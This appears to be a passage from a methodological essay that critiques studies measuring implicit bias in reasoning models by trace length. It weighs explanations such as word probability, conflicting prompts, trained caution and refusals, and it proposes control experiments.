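The task also differs from the human test, in which people sort words from all four categories as fast as they can and the shared keys cause the interference. The model sorts only the group words, has no time limit and has already read the rule that gives the answer. The model's task is closer to the Stroop task of naming ink colors. Extra tokens in the incompatible condition show that the model wrote more when the rule went against a common association, which could happen for several reasons.

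### Length and probability of the wording

The two conditions use the same words in a different order, so longer prompts or rarer names can't explain the result. Prompt length may also matter little for some models. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found no clear correlation between prompt length and the length of o1's reasoning, although it compared very different tasks.

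But some combinations of words are more common than others. Women may appear in text alongside words about family more often than men do, and language models learn from such regularities. This could affect trace length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, performed better and used fewer reasoning tokens on more probable tasks and examples. An improbable task might be to form an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. A model could therefore use more tokens on an uncommon pairing because it is uncommon, not because the model is prejudiced.

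Probability is only partly a rival explanation. If "association" just means that a model has learned which words tend to occur together, an improbable pairing is nearly the same thing as an incompatible one. Probability becomes a rival when "bias" means that the model rates one group as worse than another. Researchers could separate these explanations with cases where the more common phrase contradicts the stereotype. For example, writers specify "male nurse" more often than "female nurse" because they tend to mention what is unusual. If phrase frequency determined trace length, a rule that assigned men to nursing would produce shorter traces than one that assigned women to it.

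A more recent paper, *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a mechanism that has nothing to do with social groups. It reports that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. To test this, Dang and colleagues removed the question partway through, which reduced redundant reasoning, and planted a guess, which also changed how much the model overthought. In the token-scored test, the common association could supply a guess of "career" for Steve while the rule requires "family". The extra tokens would then come from a real conflict, but the same kind of conflict would arise over a trick question in arithmetic.

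### A question that contradicts the rule

The prompts may also create a conflict of their own. Lee and Lai publish ten of their 20 versions of the question, and four of those ten don't refer back to the instructions. One of the four asks for the best category for the word. If the rule is that flowers are unpleasant, a model given "rose" could still reasonably answer "pleasant", so it has to work out whether the question calls for the rule or its own judgment. This conflict doesn't arise in the compatible condition, where both give the same answer.

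This would explain why the effect was so large for flowers, since calling a rose unpleasant contradicts common knowledge more obviously than linking men with the arts does. If it is right, the extra tokens should be concentrated in the questions that don't mention the rule, which Lee and Lai could check with the data they already have. Their statistical analysis allows some wordings to produce longer traces overall, but assumes the condition has the same effect for every wording.

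### Caution and refusals

Developers train models to be careful with requests about race and gender, and this caution can add tokens too. In the compatible condition, o3-mini wrote about five times as many tokens for White and Black names as for flowers and insects, though the rules were equally simple in both tests.

If caution added the same number of tokens to both conditions, it would cancel out when researchers subtract one from the other. But caution probably depends on the pairing:

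observed difference = tokens added by conflict + (caution in incompatible condition − caution in compatible condition)

For Claude, conflict added 21 tokens on flowers and 30 on weapons, assuming that neither test prompted much caution. If conflict also added 25 on careers and families, where the observed difference was −67, caution would have to add 92 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype than when it reversed it. That is possible for a model whose developers trained it not to endorse stereotypes. By the same formula, a model with a difference of zero might have no association, or a strong one that caution offsets.

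Refusals are evidence of such caution. Claude refused 21% of all requests, gpt-oss-20b 19% and o3-mini 6%, nearly always on the race tests. About 84% of Claude's refusals were in the compatible condition, where the rule linked Black names with unpleasant words, while 85% of o3-mini's were in the incompatible condition.

Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because they were longer than answers, but this creates a selection problem. Their totals imply that Claude refused roughly four in five of the compatible race requests and only one in seven of the incompatible ones. The compatible average therefore comes from the minority of attempts in which Claude went along with the stereotype, perhaps after more deliberation than usual. They report that including the refusals did not substantially change Claude's effect sizes. This is surprising, since long refusals in the compatible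 condition should have strengthened the reversal. The table may contain an error, because the confidence interval for one race test is identical with and without the refusals, even though including them nearly doubles the number of responses.

Selection can't explain the reversal on gender, where Claude refused only 13 requests. Trained caution remains the most plausible explanation there, but the study didn't test it directly. The paper describes the mechanism as an open question in one place and attributes the reversal to safety mechanisms in another.

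### Traces that mention the test

Some of the extra text in Claude's traces was about the test itself. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared in 1,672 of them, compared with seven of R1's and none of gpt-oss-20b's or Qwen's. (OpenAI doesn't release o3-mini's traces.) A model that recognizes a famous test of prejudice and comments on it will use more tokens, regardless of what it associates with the names.

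Discussion of the test could have contributed to Claude's reversal on race. Among the race requests Claude answered, about 69% of traces in the compatible condition mentioned the IAT, compared with 47% in the incompatible condition, where its traces were shorter. Lee and Lai doubt this explanation because they counted 1,231 mentions in the incompatible condition and only 441 in the compatible one. But they counted mentions only in requests that Claude answered, and it answered far fewer compatible ones. Discussion of the test can't have contributed to the reversal on gender, which was larger, because only two traces across the three gender tests mentioned the IAT.

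The researchers also used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. One group, which included "bias", "stereotype" and "racial", made up 88% of Claude's reasoning but less than 4% of any other model's. The 88% covers all ten tests, including those about flowers and weapons, so the topic probably also captured Claude's general style. The other models hardly discussed bias but still wrote more in the incompatible condition, so such discussion can't be the usual cause of the effect.

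### Two similarly offensive posts

The content moderation experiment avoids several of these problems because its instructions don't go against common sense. Davidson built 210,000 artificial posts by varying the slur, the topic, the user's race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. Each person saw 15 random pairs of posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. The models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, the choice had to depend on the other features.

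Traces were longer when the two posts were closer in offensiveness, not when the posts were more offensive. Trained caution on offensive material would instead have made traces longest where the slurs were worst. People took 69% longer when neither post contained a slur than when one post was racist and the other had no slur, and the models used between 109% and 1,009% more tokens. The pattern also held for pairs with different slurs. Without the identical pairs, the grouped correlations between human times and token counts were still 0.72 to 0.88.

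Davidson also checked whether averaging alone had produced the high correlations. Sorting the pairs into random groups of the same size gave correlations of about 0.14 to 0.19, as low as those for single decisions. The high values therefore depend on grouping the pairs by content.

The content of the reasoning also supports the explanation. Raters coded 200 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summaries for the factors they mentioned. The topic of the posts came up in 95% of summaries when the slurs were the same and 78% when they differed. Replies and likes also came up more often when the slurs were the same. At least some of the extra text evidently dealt with the considerations that the experiment had made more important.

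Davidson doesn't claim that people and models reach their decisions by similar internal processes, and the summaries could be rationalizations. The models may also have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons. Davidson notes that trace length would be no less useful for finding difficult decisions if they had. Models chose the same post as the person in 51% to 63% of cases on the fifth of pairs with the longest traces, compared with 75% to 95% on the fifth with the shortest. A moderation team could use long traces to select cases for human review without deciding whether the model had made an effort.

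### Controls for the association test

The token-scored association test needs similar controls. Each of these would help to isolate one explanation:

| Possible source of the extra tokens | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable combinations of words | Neutral pairs that are equally common in text, such as salt with pepper and bread with butter, then swapped | Swapping them adds as many tokens as reversing a stereotype |
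| A question that contradicts the rule | Questions that tell the model to apply the rule even if it seems wrong | Most of the difference disappears |
| Trained caution | The same model before and after safety training | The difference on race and gender changes, but not on flowers |
| Discussion of the test | Coding each sentence of the trace and leaving out those about bias or the IAT | The difference disappears from the remaining text |

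Lee and Lai compare compatible pairings only with incompatible ones, so their results don't show whether incompatible pairings lengthen the traces or compatible ones shorten them. A condition with an arbitrary rule, such as linking men with triangles and women with squares, would provide a baseline.

The neutral pairs need to match the social ones in strength as well as frequency. Otherwise, a larger effect for flowers than for gender might only mean that the flower association is stronger. Models may also handle stereotypes differently from other associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored association tests by the models' answers instead of their token counts. Turning on reasoning reduced the measured bias by up to 91% in some settings, but its effects differed between social and non-social tests.

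### "Hesitation" and "bias"

A version of Lee and Lai's study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Lai (2026) describes the results for general readers in *When AI Hesitates* and states that "More reasoning tokens means more effort." The journal paper is more cautious. It warns against inappropriate anthropomorphism and points out that the models, unlike people taking the IAT, were not told to answer quickly.

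People who hesitate delay an answer because they are undecided. A longer trace could reflect something similar, but a model might also restate an odd rule before applying it, even when the answer is settled from the start. The probes that Boppana and colleagues used to find when an answer is settled could distinguish these cases. "Hesitation" would be a reasonable description if the predicted answer switched between "career" and "family" during the trace, but misleading if it stayed the same throughout. Kambhampati and colleagues would probably object to the word either way, since they reject even "thinking" as a name for these tokens.

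"Bias" is a stronger claim because it suggests unequal treatment. In a web summary of the study, also titled *Implicit Bias-like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee imagines a system that screens job applications and does more processing for a woman in engineering, which might lead to errors or a less favorable evaluation. It might also lead to a more careful evaluation, since extra reasoning sometimes improves accuracy. The token counts aren't evidence for either outcome. To find out, researchers would have to give models applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and check whether the applications that produce longer traces also receive worse decisions.

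Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, used tests scored by the models' answers and found that stronger associations in ten models predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions. A token score would need a similar result before it could count as a measure of bias.

Claude's results show why we can't yet interpret the score on its own. If using more tokens in the incompatible condition indicates a stereotype, then using more in the compatible condition, as Claude did, should indicate the opposite stereotype, with women associated with careers and men with families. Lee and Lai instead attribute Claude's result to safety training. They may be right, but if a positive score indicates bias and a negative score indicates a correction for bias, almost any difference fits the theory. To test their explanation, researchers would need independent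 evidence of safety training's effect, such as a comparison of the same model with and without it.
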